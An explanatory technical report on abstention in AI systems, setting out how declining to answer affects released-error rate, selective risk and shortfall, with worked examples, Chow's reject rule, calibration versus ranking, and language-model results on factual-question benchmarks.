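# Which AI failure rates can be bounded by abstention alone and which need capability gains

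## What abstention changes: wrong answers released, errors among answers, and answers never given

In artificial intelligence, abstention means declining to answer a question or act on a case. A program that reads medical scans can leave a difficult one to a radiologist, a chatbot can reply "I don't know", and a software agent can stop halfway through a task and hand it to a person. Engineers have studied the idea since the 1950s, mostly under the names "reject option" and "selective classification". A system that abstains can give fewer wrong answers without becoming more capable, because it gives fewer answers.

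How much abstention achieves depends on which failure one wants to prevent. A system can make some failure rates as low as desired by declining enough cases. Others stay the same or get worse, and they fall only if the system gets more cases right, becomes better at recognising its own errors, or has a reliable fallback for the cases it declines. Anyone using abstention as a safety measure therefore has to specify first which rate must stay low, and that requires a few definitions.

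### The gate and the confidence score

A system that can abstain produces an output for each case and decides whether to release it. The rule that makes this decision is the gate. Most gates use a confidence score, a number meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be correct, and release the output only if the score reaches a threshold. The usual method, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes it, is to learn the function that produces the score and then set the threshold. For a classifier, the most popular score is the largest probability that the model assigns to any label.

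In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) describe gates that filter inputs before the model runs, gates that also use the model's output, and single models for which "reject" is one more possible answer. An input filter can catch a case unlike anything in the training data, which the survey calls novelty rejection. It is much less useful for ambiguity rejection, where the input looks ordinary but the model cannot reliably determine the right answer, because the filter has no access to the model's uncertainty estimates. The survey also notes that more training data will not resolve every ambiguity. If two patients have identical test results but different diseases, a model that receives only those results will get one of them wrong however many such patients it is trained on. It can avoid the error only by abstaining or by getting a more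 informative test.

Full accuracy, written *a*, is the share of all cases that the system would get right if it never abstained. Coverage, written *c*, is the share of all cases in which the gate releases the system's output. A gate can move coverage anywhere between 0 and 1 but has no effect on full accuracy.

### Three failure rates and a thousand questions

For every case that enters such a system, the gate releases a correct output, releases a wrong one, or withholds the output. *R*, *W* and *D* are the respective shares of all cases with these outcomes, so *R* + *W* + *D* = 1 and *c* = *R* + *W*. These shares give three failure rates.

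The released-error rate, *W*, is the share of all cases, including declined ones, in which the system releases a wrong output. Selective risk, *W*/*c*, is the share of released outputs that are wrong. The shortfall rate, *W* + *D*, is the share of all cases in which the system either releases a wrong output or abstains.

The released-error rate and selective risk count the same wrong answers, but the released-error rate divides them by all inputs and selective risk divides them by answered inputs. The released-error rate therefore equals coverage times selective risk. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls the released-error rate "generalized risk" and explains when to use each measure. A patient whose scan the system has accepted wants to know the selective risk, which is the probability of an error given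 that the system has answered. A hospital planning to send all its scans through the system wants to know the released-error rate, which is the probability that any given scan will end in a "silent" failure, an error that nobody has flagged.

An example shows how far apart the three can move. Suppose a system faces 1,000 questions and, with no gate, answers 800 of them correctly, so that *a* is 80%. Now add a gate that withholds half the answers at random. Of the 500 answers that remain, about 400 are right and 100 are wrong. Released errors have halved, from 200 to 100, and a developer could truthfully advertise a 50% cut in wrong answers. Yet selective risk is still 20%, because a user who receives an answer has the same one-in-five chance of being misled as before. And the shortfall has tripled, from 200 questions to 600: 100 with a wrong answer and 500 with no answer at all. The same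 arithmetic for some other gates looks like this:

| Gate | Right, released | Wrong, released | Declined | Selective risk | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases everything | 800 | 200 | 0 | 20% | 200 |
| Withholds half at random | 400 | 100 | 500 | 20% | 600 |
| Withholds 500 right answers | 300 | 200 | 500 | 40% | 700 |
| Withholds exactly the wrong answers | 800 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 200 |
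| Withholds everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | undefined | 1,000 |

Withholding more answers can never raise the released-error rate, since removing an answer cannot add a wrong one. This makes a limit on that rate easy to meet. If the developer has to keep released errors below 2% of all questions, the random gate is enough, even though it uses no information about which answers are wrong. If it answers 50 questions out of 1,000, on average 10 of those answers will be wrong, which is 1% of all questions.

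A bound on selective risk is harder to meet. Selective risk falls only when the gate withholds a larger fraction of the wrong answers than of the right ones, and it rises under a gate that withholds only right answers, like the perverse one in the table. Low selective risk therefore requires either high accuracy when the model answers everything or a confidence score that helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The next section covers how low selective risk can go at a given coverage.

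### Why a gate cannot reduce the shortfall

The shortfall behaves differently again, and the reason takes only a line or two to prove. A gate that selects among the system's own outputs can release a correct output only where the system produced one. The system produces correct outputs in a share *a* of cases, so *R* cannot exceed *a*. The shortfall rate is *W* + *D*, which equals 1 − *R*, so it cannot be less than 1 − *a*. More exactly:

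shortfall rate = (1 − *a*) + share of cases in which the gate withholds a correct output

In the example, the random gate withholds 400 correct answers, which add to the 200 wrong ones to give the shortfall of 600. An ideal gate, which withholds exactly the wrong answers, turns 200 wrong answers into 200 missing ones. This may well be worth doing, but the shortfall stays at 200, the same as with no gate.

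At the other extreme, a system that always abstains has a released-error rate of zero, however incapable it is. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that a classifier trivially reaches zero risk by rejecting every input. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the same observation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* about a language model that replies "I don't know" to everything. (Selective risk is undefined at zero coverage, because it is a share of released answers and there are none.) Abstention alone can reduce the released-error rate to any level, but it can never reduce the shortfall rate below 1 − *a*.

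The bound on the shortfall holds only if the gate does nothing but select. If a low confidence score makes the system search the web and try again, the second attempt may well be right, but the extra correct answers come from the search. They can also come from a fallback, which is whatever handles a declined case (a person, another system, a safe stop, or nothing). If a radiologist reads the declined scans and finds tumours the program missed, the hospital's overall shortfall drops but the program's does not. Training a model to abstain can also change the answers it still gives, in which case *a* has changed and must be measured again.

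Real models show the same pattern. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The released-error rate fell by about two thirds, from 75% to 26%. Selective risk fell much less, from roughly 76% to 54%, so more than half of the newer model's answers were still false. The shortfall rate rose from 76% to 78%. The newer model therefore gave slightly fewer correct answers, although the error rates alone would suggest that it was far better at answering questions. The comparison mixes the effect of declining with any other differences between the models, and it does not show how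 many of the declined questions the newer model would have got right.

The bound also helps explain why developers were slow to build models that abstain. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". The score on such a benchmark is *R*, which is one minus the shortfall rate. Abstaining can never raise this score, but guessing occasionally does. For example, a model that makes up a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Developers who train and select models to do well on these benchmarks are therefore selecting for guessing. OpenAI proposes subtracting more for a confident error than for an admission of uncertainty, which would make the score depend on the released-error rate.

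### Harm from a wrong output and harm from a missing one

Which of these rates should be kept low depends on how the harm happens. Suppose a program recommends drug doses to a doctor. A wrong recommendation can injure the patient if the doctor follows it. If the program abstains, the doctor works out the dose without it, much as doctors did before such programs existed. Abstention is a safeguard here because the harm comes from wrong outputs, and the relevant measure is the released-error rate. For a doctor deciding whether to trust a recommendation the program has already given, it is selective risk.

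When a program looks for tumours in scans, the most serious harm is a tumour that nobody finds. If the program declines a scan and no one else reads it, the patient is spared a false all-clear, which might have led them to ignore later symptoms, but the tumour still goes undetected. This harm comes from a missing output, so it counts towards the shortfall. The bound applies to any group of cases, including patients who have tumours. If the program would detect 80 of 100 tumours with no gate, it will miss at least 20 with any gate. The developer could catch more tumours by making the program quicker to call a scan suspicious, which would also raise more false alarms, but this changes the program's answers rather than withholding some of them.

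*A Multiclass Sequential Hypothesis Test With Applications in Pattern Recognition* (Hong, 1971) draws much the same distinction for machines that read printed text. It separates the probability that a machine is wrong when it reports a "Q" from the probability that it fails to recognise a "B" that is on the page. Hong uses the distinction to criticise the standard rejection rule of the time, which minimised the share of rejected characters for a given total error rate. In a counterexample with three equally likely classes, the rule rejects every member of one class, so the machine never detects that class even though the total error rate meets its target. Similarly, if tumours are rare and every scan that contains one looks ambiguous, a gate on a tumour detector can decline all of those scans and still have a low error rate and high coverage. An average over all cases is therefore little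 use for harm through missing outputs, and the developer has to state the shortfall for the cases in which a missing answer causes the harm.

Many systems can cause harm both by giving a wrong answer and by giving none. The dose program is one of them on a night when no doctor can take over, because a patient who gets no dose may be as badly off as one who gets the wrong dose. Whether withholding an answer causes harm therefore depends on the fallback, whose own drawbacks and error rates this report discusses later.

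### From Chow's rule to selective classification

The rejection rule that Hong was criticising came from C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the field to a paper Chow published in 1957. His 1970 paper worked out how the error rate and the reject rate trade off against each other. Chow's rule is to reject a case whenever the probability of the most likely label falls below a threshold. If each wrong output carries a penalty of 1 and each rejection a smaller penalty *d*, then releasing an output that has probability *p* of being wrong carries an average penalty of *p*, while rejecting it carries a penalty of *d*. The system therefore does better to release the output when *p* is below *d* and reject it when *p* is above *d*. With *d* at 0.1, the system answers only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. With *d* at zero,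 it answers only when it is certain, which for most systems means never. Hellman and Raviv (1970) stated more generally, in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, that the relative penalties for error and rejection determine the best threshold.

It can be hard to say how much worse an error is than a rejection, particularly when they do different kinds of damage. A developer can instead set the highest acceptable selective risk and maximize coverage, or set the coverage and minimize selective risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that the same kind of rule as Chow's is optimal for both versions. The rule answers the cases with the lowest expected error, rejects those with the highest, and if necessary chooses at random among cases exactly on the threshold. A developer therefore doesn't need to decide how bad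 a rejection is before building a gate. But the proof assumes that the true probability of error is known for each case. Real systems have only estimates, and much of the difficulty with abstention comes from errors in those estimates.

El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the field much of its present vocabulary in 2010. They adopted the term "selective classification", defined a selective classifier as a classifier paired with a selection function, and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage. They also asked how much coverage a system can keep if it must never make a mistake. Their strategy considers every hypothesis (a candidate rule for labelling cases) that fits the training data perfectly, and answers only where all of those hypotheses agree. If one of the candidates is the true rule, every answer is correct. When the number of candidates is finite, the guaranteed limit on the share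 of cases rejected shrinks in proportion to one over the number of training examples. When the number is infinite, this guarantee can fail. Even for simple linear classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener give a distribution of cases on which any learner that ensures zero error has to reject everything, although the problem has no noise and a perfect classifier exists.

### What counts as abstaining for a language model

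Chow's machine either named a character or rejected it, but a language model's reply can be harder to classify. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and lists five ways a model may express it. The model can say that it cannot assist, dispute the question, lay out several perspectives without choosing one, answer cautiously with a disclaimer about risk, or decline to give a concrete answer because it lacks knowledge. Some replies are partial abstentions, as when a model says that it cannot answer and then guesses anyway. The survey treats ignoring or reframing the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

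Wen and colleagues also separate three grounds for abstaining. The query may be ambiguous or ask for something that nobody could know. The model may lack the knowledge. Or answering may conflict with human values, for instance by putting someone's safety or privacy at risk. An ordinary confidence score mainly addresses the lack of knowledge. A model can be confident and correct about how to do something dangerous, so a gate meant to stop that answer needs a different signal. The arithmetic for wrong answers also applies to harmful ones. A model that refuses every request never gives harmful help, whatever its other abilities.

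All three rates depend on sorting each reply into right, wrong or declined, and some replies are hard to classify. If a model puts a disclaimer before a false answer and the evaluator counts the reply as an abstention, the released-error rate drops even though the user has still read the false statement. If someone asks for the name of a king who never existed, "there was no such king" is correct and should count towards full accuracy. An evaluator who records it as a refusal will understate what the system can do. For the rest of the analysis, abstention covers refusing, stopping and handing over to someone else. A reply that gives the user an answer to act on counts as released, however heavily the model hedges it.

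## The lowest error rate a gate can reach

How far a gate can lower selective risk depends on how many right answers the system produces and how well the gate's information separates them from wrong ones. Once the gate has released every right answer, it can raise coverage further only by releasing wrong ones. Each of these two limits sets a floor, the lowest possible selective risk at a given coverage. Comparing the two floors with a target shows whether the threshold, the confidence score or the system's answers have to change.

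### The perfect-ordering floor

Suppose a gate could release every correct output before any wrong one. With the system that answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, it could release up to 800 answers without an error. If it released 900, 100 would be wrong, for a selective risk of 100/900, or about 11%. At full coverage, the risk would equal the system's overall error rate of 20%.

The general formula follows from the same count. The gate releases a share *c* of all cases, and at most a share *a* can be correct, so the wrong outputs make up at least *c* − *a*. Dividing by *c* gives the perfect-ordering floor:

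lowest selective risk = 0 if *c* ≤ *a*, and 1 − *a*/*c* if *c* > *a*

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, call this curve optimal in hindsight because it can be drawn only after every answer is marked. Their example is a neural network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories and gets 29% of them wrong. When the gate released only the half of the answers with the highest confidence scores, about 6% of them were wrong. The floor for this network is zero up to 71% coverage, because 71% of its answers were right. The 6% arose because the score ranked some wrong answers above right ones.

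Rearranging the formula turns it into a requirement on the system. To reach selective risk *r* at coverage *c*, full accuracy must satisfy

*a* ≥ *c*(1 − *r*)

For a risk of 0.1% at 95% coverage, the required accuracy is 0.95 × 0.999, or 94.9%. A system with 90% accuracy cannot meet that target with any confidence score, because its lowest possible error rate at 95% coverage is 5.3%. Relaxing the permitted risk tenfold, to 1%, lowers the required accuracy only to 94.1%, while halving the coverage halves it. When the permitted risk is small, the required accuracy is roughly equal to the coverage.

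On SimpleQA, for example, o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and declined 1%, so it would have got at most 25% right if it had answered them all. If a gate had limited it to answering 48% of the questions, as many as gpt-5-thinking-mini answered, close to half of its answers would have been wrong even if the gate had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one.

A system needs at least 94.9% accuracy to reach 0.1% risk at 95% coverage, but that accuracy is far from sufficient. A system with 99.9% accuracy meets the risk target without a gate. Abstention can therefore make the difference only for systems between those two accuracies, and whether they meet the target depends on the confidence score.

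### The signal floor

A real gate selects which answers to withhold using a signal, such as a confidence score, without access to whether each answer is wrong. It can't distinguish between cases with the same signal value, so among those cases it can do no better than select at random.

Each case is assigned the error rate among all cases with the same signal value. Cases are then released from the lowest error rate to the highest until the released share reaches *c*. The signal floor is the average error rate over the released cases. No other gate with the same signal and coverage can go lower on average. A gate that selects differently withholds some of these cases and releases others with an error rate at least as high, so swapping them back would keep the coverage the same without adding expected errors.

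Take a system facing 1,000 cases, with a signal that sorts them into three groups:

| Group | Cases | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 600 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Medium | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Hard | 100 | 67% | 67 |

The system makes 100 errors, so its full accuracy is 90%. The two floors are:

| Coverage | Perfect-ordering floor | Signal floor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.5% |
| 60% | 0 | 0.5% |
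| 75% | 0 | 2.4% |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7% |
| 95% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

At 90% coverage, the gate releases the easy and medium cases, with 33 expected errors among 900 answers. With perfect ordering, all 900 released answers would be right.

If the target selective risk is 0.1%, no threshold reaches it. Lowering coverage from 60% to 30%, or to 1%, means answering fewer easy cases, but each answer still has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The signal floor is a running average that starts at the error rate of the safest group, so it can never fall below that rate. Releasing only 200 of the easy cases would, however, meet a 0.1% limit on the *released-error rate*.

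To get selective risk below 0.5%, the developer needs either better information about the easy cases or better answers to them. If a further test showed that all three errors were among 100 of the 600 easy cases, the gate could release the other 500 with no errors. A model that got only one easy case in a thousand wrong would also meet the target, without any change to the signal.

The signal floor assumes that the developer knows the error rate for each signal value. A gate that releases the cases with the highest scores may do worse, because a higher score may not always mean a lower error rate. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that rejecting more cases usually lowers selective risk, but not always. If a model is most confident on a kind of trick question that it nearly always gets wrong, a stricter threshold will increase the proportion of trick questions among those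 it answers.

### Chow's rule and the two constrained versions

Chow's rule is one way to decide where to stop releasing cases. It answers only if the probability of error is below *d*, the penalty for abstaining when a wrong answer has a penalty of 1. In the three-group example, setting *d* to 0.05 means releasing the easy cases and declining the rest. The expected total penalty is then 3 for errors plus 400 × 0.05 for abstentions, or 23, compared with 38 if the gate also releases the medium cases and 100 if it releases everything. If *d* is 0.2, releasing the medium cases becomes worthwhile. If *d* is less than 0.005, the gate should decline every case.

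Evaluators of language models have recently adopted the same rule as a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so an error loses nine points at a threshold of 90%. Jiang (2026) shows in *Answer or Abstain* that this is Chow's rule with *d* = 1 − *t*. When there are only two possible answers, abstaining never helps at thresholds up to 50%, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

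Hellman and Raviv derived a limit on the share of cases Chow's rule can decline. Every declined case has an error probability of at least *d*, so the declined cases alone contribute at least *d* times their share to the system's error rate at full coverage. The declined share therefore cannot exceed (1 − *a*)/*d*. If a system is wrong in 1% of cases at full coverage and abstaining counts as a tenth as bad as an error, the rule declines at most 10% of cases.

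The two constrained versions maximize coverage at a fixed selective risk or minimize selective risk at a fixed coverage. Both release cases in the same order as Chow's rule and differ only in where they stop. Franc and colleagues showed that this holds for any given classifier, even a poor one, and that the gate must rank cases by error probability but does not need the probabilities themselves.

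To maximize coverage at a fixed risk, the gate keeps releasing cases as long as their average risk stays within the limit. With a limit of 2%, it can release all 600 easy cases and about 112 of the medium ones, for a coverage of 71%. The low risk of the easy cases keeps the average within the limit, but a patient whose scan is one of the 112 medium cases still faces a 10% risk, five times the limit. If the limit is meant to protect each person individually, the developer should apply Chow's rule with *d* at 2%, which releases only the easy cases. To minimize risk at a fixed coverage of 80%, the gate releases the easy cases and 200 medium ones, for a selective risk of 2.9%.

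How much abstention helps also depends on the kind of problem. Jiang analyses systems that learn a two-label rule from examples, with a penalty of 1 for an abstention and 1/(1 − *t*) for an error, and compares the lowest worst-case penalty with and without abstention. At a threshold of 90%, abstaining can reduce this penalty by a factor of five at most. When the rule is a single cut-off on a line, the reduction factor grows in proportion to the penalty for an error, because the only doubtful cases lie between the highest known negative example and the lowest known positive one. When the rule is an interval, the factor stays below a constant once there are enough examples, however large the penalty for an error. A short interval that contains none of the training examples could lie in any gap between them, so a learner that abstained on every doubtful case would abstain on nearly everything.

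### Calibration and ranking

Chow's rule compares the probability of error with a fixed cost, so it needs accurate probabilities. The two constrained versions need only the order of those probabilities. Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a confidence score. A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so that nine in ten answers with a score of 90% are right. A score ranks well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

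A score can be well calibrated without ranking cases correctly, and vice versa. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) points out that a model which always predicts the overall average is perfectly calibrated. In the three-group example, a score of 90% for every case is correct on average, but a gate that uses it can only pick cases at random, so its signal floor is 10% at every coverage. A score of 99% for easy cases, 98% for medium ones and 97% for hard ones is badly calibrated, since only 33% of the answers to hard cases are right. But it ranks the groups correctly, so the floors are still 0.5% at 60% coverage and 3.7% at 90%.

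Fisch and colleagues note that the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, splits into a calibration part and a "sharpness" part. The constant 90% score has a Brier score of 0.090, while a score that gave each group its true accuracy would have 0.052. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from telling the groups apart.

According to *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), how well a score ranks cases by likely correctness determines the performance of a gate that thresholds it. Researchers often measure either this ranking or calibration, but not both. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that work on calibration usually reports calibration error without risk and coverage, and work on selective prediction does the reverse.

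Chow's rule works badly when confidence scores are poorly calibrated. If an abstention counts as 5% of an error and the scores are 99%, 98% and 97%, the gate releases everything, for a total loss of 100 when 23 was possible. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A more common remedy is to recalibrate the scores before applying Chow's rule, as *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) does for an AI agent that turns clinical questions into database queries. Putting the threshold in a language model's instructions is no substitute for this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o, an older model, abstained on 47% of questions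 at a threshold of only 10%.

Chow showed in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) that, with calibrated probabilities, one can calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold *d*, without marking any answers. If the scores are true probabilities, the cases that the gate starts to release as *d* rises past 10% are wrong 10% of the time. Multiplying the share of cases released at each step by the value of *d* there, and adding up the results, gives the error rate.

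Recalibration barely lowers either floor. Most methods pass the score through an increasing function, which might turn 99%, 98% and 97% into 99.5%, 90% and 33%. The numbers are now accurate, but their order is the same, so at any coverage the gate releases the same cases and makes the same errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes this argument and examines a partial exception, temperature scaling. This method, the most widely used, divides a model's raw output for each label by a constant before converting the outputs into probabilities. It can change the order of the cases only when there are three or more labels, because the top probability then also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. In the paper's example, one case has a confidence of 0.576 and another 0.512. Dividing the raw outputs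 by 3 changes these to 0.411 and 0.428, so a gate would release the second case first.

Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are very rare because the confidence of two cases can be equal only at isolated temperatures. This is not a good argument, because two cases that cross at one temperature stay swapped at higher temperatures unless they cross again. A pair can therefore change places if the crossing lies anywhere between the original temperature and the fitted one. The paper's experiments are better evidence. With three image classifiers of different sizes, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks improved selective performance the most. Some recalibration methods can make ranking worse. Histogram binning, for example, gives every case in a bin the same score, so the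 gate has no basis for choosing among them.

### Why real gates fall short of perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot define the selective classification gap as the amount by which a gate's selective risk exceeds the perfect-ordering floor at the same coverage. They bound it by the sum of five terms:

| Term | Where the error comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | The input does not determine the right answer | More informative inputs, or cleaner labels |
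| Approximation | The model's answers fall short of the best possible from that input | A better model |
| Ranking | The score places riskier cases ahead of safer ones | A better score |
| Statistical | The test set is finite | More test data |
| Remaining | Incomplete training, or cases unlike the training data | Better training, and methods for handling the change |

The statistical term shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of test cases, so more test data makes the developer's estimate more precise without changing how the system behaves.

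The list is a useful guide to remedies, but the mathematics behind it mixes two ways of ordering cases. One orders them by actual correctness, with every right answer ahead of every wrong one, and gives the perfect-ordering floor. The other orders them by the probability that the answer is right, given the input. Rabanser and Papernot describe their benchmark using the second ordering but give the formula for the first. They state that the formula assumes no Bayes noise, in which case the two orderings can agree, but their extended proof tries to derive it without that assumption. The proof wrongly claims that if the average probability of being right is *a*, at least a share *a* of cases must have a probability of exactly 1. The share is *at most* *a*. For example, if every answer has a 90% chance of being right, *a* is 90% but no answer has a probability of 1.

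In the three-group example, if the groups capture everything the input reveals about whether an answer will be right, then 0.5% is the lowest selective risk that any score computed from that input can reach at 60% coverage. A perfect ordering would reach zero, but no such score can produce one.

The approximation term has a separate flaw. For a task with labels 0 and 1, it measures the difference between the probability that the model is right and the probability that the label is 1. A flawless classifier therefore has a large approximation error whenever it predicts 0, while a classifier that always predicts 1 has no approximation error, even when only a tenth of the labels are 1. The printed bound fails in this second case. At 10% coverage, the gap is 90 percentage points, but the terms for Bayes noise, approximation and ranking add up to only 10.

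One can repair the approximation term by comparing the model's probability of being right with the best any model could achieve from the same input. The bound then holds, but it is loose, because Bayes noise and the repaired term already add up to the entire selective risk of the released cases, and the ranking term counts some of those errors again. The five terms therefore aren't separate shares of the gap.

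Keeping the two orderings apart gives a split that is exact:

selective risk = perfect-ordering floor + uncertainty left by the input + ranking error

The uncertainty left by the input is the difference between the lowest risk when ordering cases by their probability of being correct and the lowest risk when ordering them by actual correctness. Ranking error is the risk the actual gate adds beyond that. In the example, a gate that picks cases at random has a selective risk of 10% at 60% coverage. The perfect-ordering floor is zero, the uncertainty left by the input accounts for 0.5 points, and ranking error accounts for the other 9.5. A better score using the same input can remove only the ranking error.

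On many tasks, such as answering factual questions, the input settles whether a given reply is right or wrong, so the two orderings coincide. All the excess over the perfect-ordering floor then counts as ranking error, which makes it sound easier to remove than it is. To remove it completely, a score would have to recognise every wrong answer. That can take as much knowledge as answering the question, in which case a better score is itself a gain in capability.

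Rabanser and Papernot compared the 4-billion and 12-billion parameter versions of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight language model. They used ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gap was smaller for the larger model on both tests, which they attribute to its greater capacity.

It is worth checking whether the larger model also ranked its answers better. A gate that picked answers at random would have an average gap of −*a* ln *a*, which depends only on full accuracy. The fourth column of the table applies this formula to the reported accuracies, and the last divides the actual gap by the random one:

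| Model and test | Full accuracy | Average gap | Gap with a random gate | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 35% |
| 12B, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 35% |
| 4B, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 35% |
| 12B, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 37% |

In both models, ranking answers by confidence score removed a little under two thirds of the gap from perfect ordering that random selection would leave. The larger model ranked its answers about as well as the smaller one, but its remaining gap was smaller because it made fewer errors. Differing error rates also complicate the evidence on Bayes noise. The smaller model's average gap was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter, but easy questions also produce fewer errors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise.

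An average over all coverage levels can also hide the error rate at the coverage a developer needs. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) gives the example of a model that makes no errors below 40% coverage, which the area under its risk-coverage curve does not show. A developer with a particular coverage in mind should compare systems at that coverage.

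### Threshold, score or answers

Suppose a developer needs a selective risk of at most *r* at a coverage of at least *c*. The two floors show what has to change. For the three-group system, with its 90% accuracy, three different targets lead to three different answers:

| Target | Accuracy required | Perfect-ordering floor | Signal floor | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% risk at 90% coverage | 85.5% | 0 | 3.7% | The threshold |
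| 0.1% risk at 60% coverage | 59.9% | 0 | 0.5% | The score |
| 0.1% risk at 95% coverage | 94.9% | 5.3% | 7.0% | The answers |

**Moving the abstention threshold** alone can meet the target if the signal floor at the required coverage is at or below it, because the system already has the accuracy and information it needs. The developer has to estimate the floor from a limited number of test cases, so the true floor may be above the target even when the estimate is just below it.

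**Improving the score** is the remedy if the system is accurate enough but the signal floor is above the target. This can be done without changing any answers. Geifman and colleagues followed an image classifier through training and measured how well its confidence scores ranked its answers. Among the 5,000 images with the lowest confidence, the ranking kept improving to the end. Among the 5,000 with the highest confidence, it improved and then deteriorated, and the finished network was one of the worst at ranking them. A demanding risk target depends on these high-confidence cases. When Geifman and colleagues scored them using earlier snapshots of the same network, the results improved on every method they compared, often by a wide margin.

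A developer can test whether a better score is possible by training a second model to predict the first one's errors. Rabanser and Papernot did this with a small network that received a classifier's internal features. The network improved only slightly on the classifier's own confidence for an easy image set with ten categories, but much more for harder sets with 100 categories of objects and 196 categories of cars. In the harder sets, the features therefore contained information about errors that the confidence score did not use. If a second model shows no improvement, a better score may still be possible, because a stronger predictor or an additional source of evidence might succeed.

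The system needs better answers if its full accuracy is below *c*(1 − *r*), because no threshold or score can then meet the target. The only alternative is to accept lower coverage. At 0.1% risk, the example system could never answer more than 90.1% of cases. The system also needs better answers when its accuracy is sufficient but no available signal can pick out the remaining errors. If the input itself leaves the answer uncertain, the system needs a more informative input rather than a larger model. Any of these changes can alter which cases are risky, so the developer has to measure both floors again afterwards.

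## Whether language models can tell which of their answers are wrong

Comparing a language model with these floors requires knowing how often it answers correctly, answers incorrectly and declines to answer. Most benchmarks report only how often it answers correctly. The company Artificial Analysis publishes enough data from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, to calculate the other two rates.

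### Similar knowledge, very different error rates

The original version of *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The model must answer from memory, without searching the web, and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, on a question that requires the heating value of coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

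The benchmark's "accuracy" is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. This is *R*, and it can be lower than full accuracy because the model may decline questions it would have got right. The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, not among all questions. A model with 90% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate therefore gave wrong answers to 5% of all questions.

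The released-error rate is accuracy minus the net score. It also equals the hallucination rate times the shortfall rate, if partially correct answers count towards the shortfall. The table applies this arithmetic to the launch results from Jackson and colleagues, to GPT-5.5's result in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and to two models in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The last column leaves out partially correct answers, so it only approximates selective risk.

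| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Approximate selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 24% |
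| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 7% |

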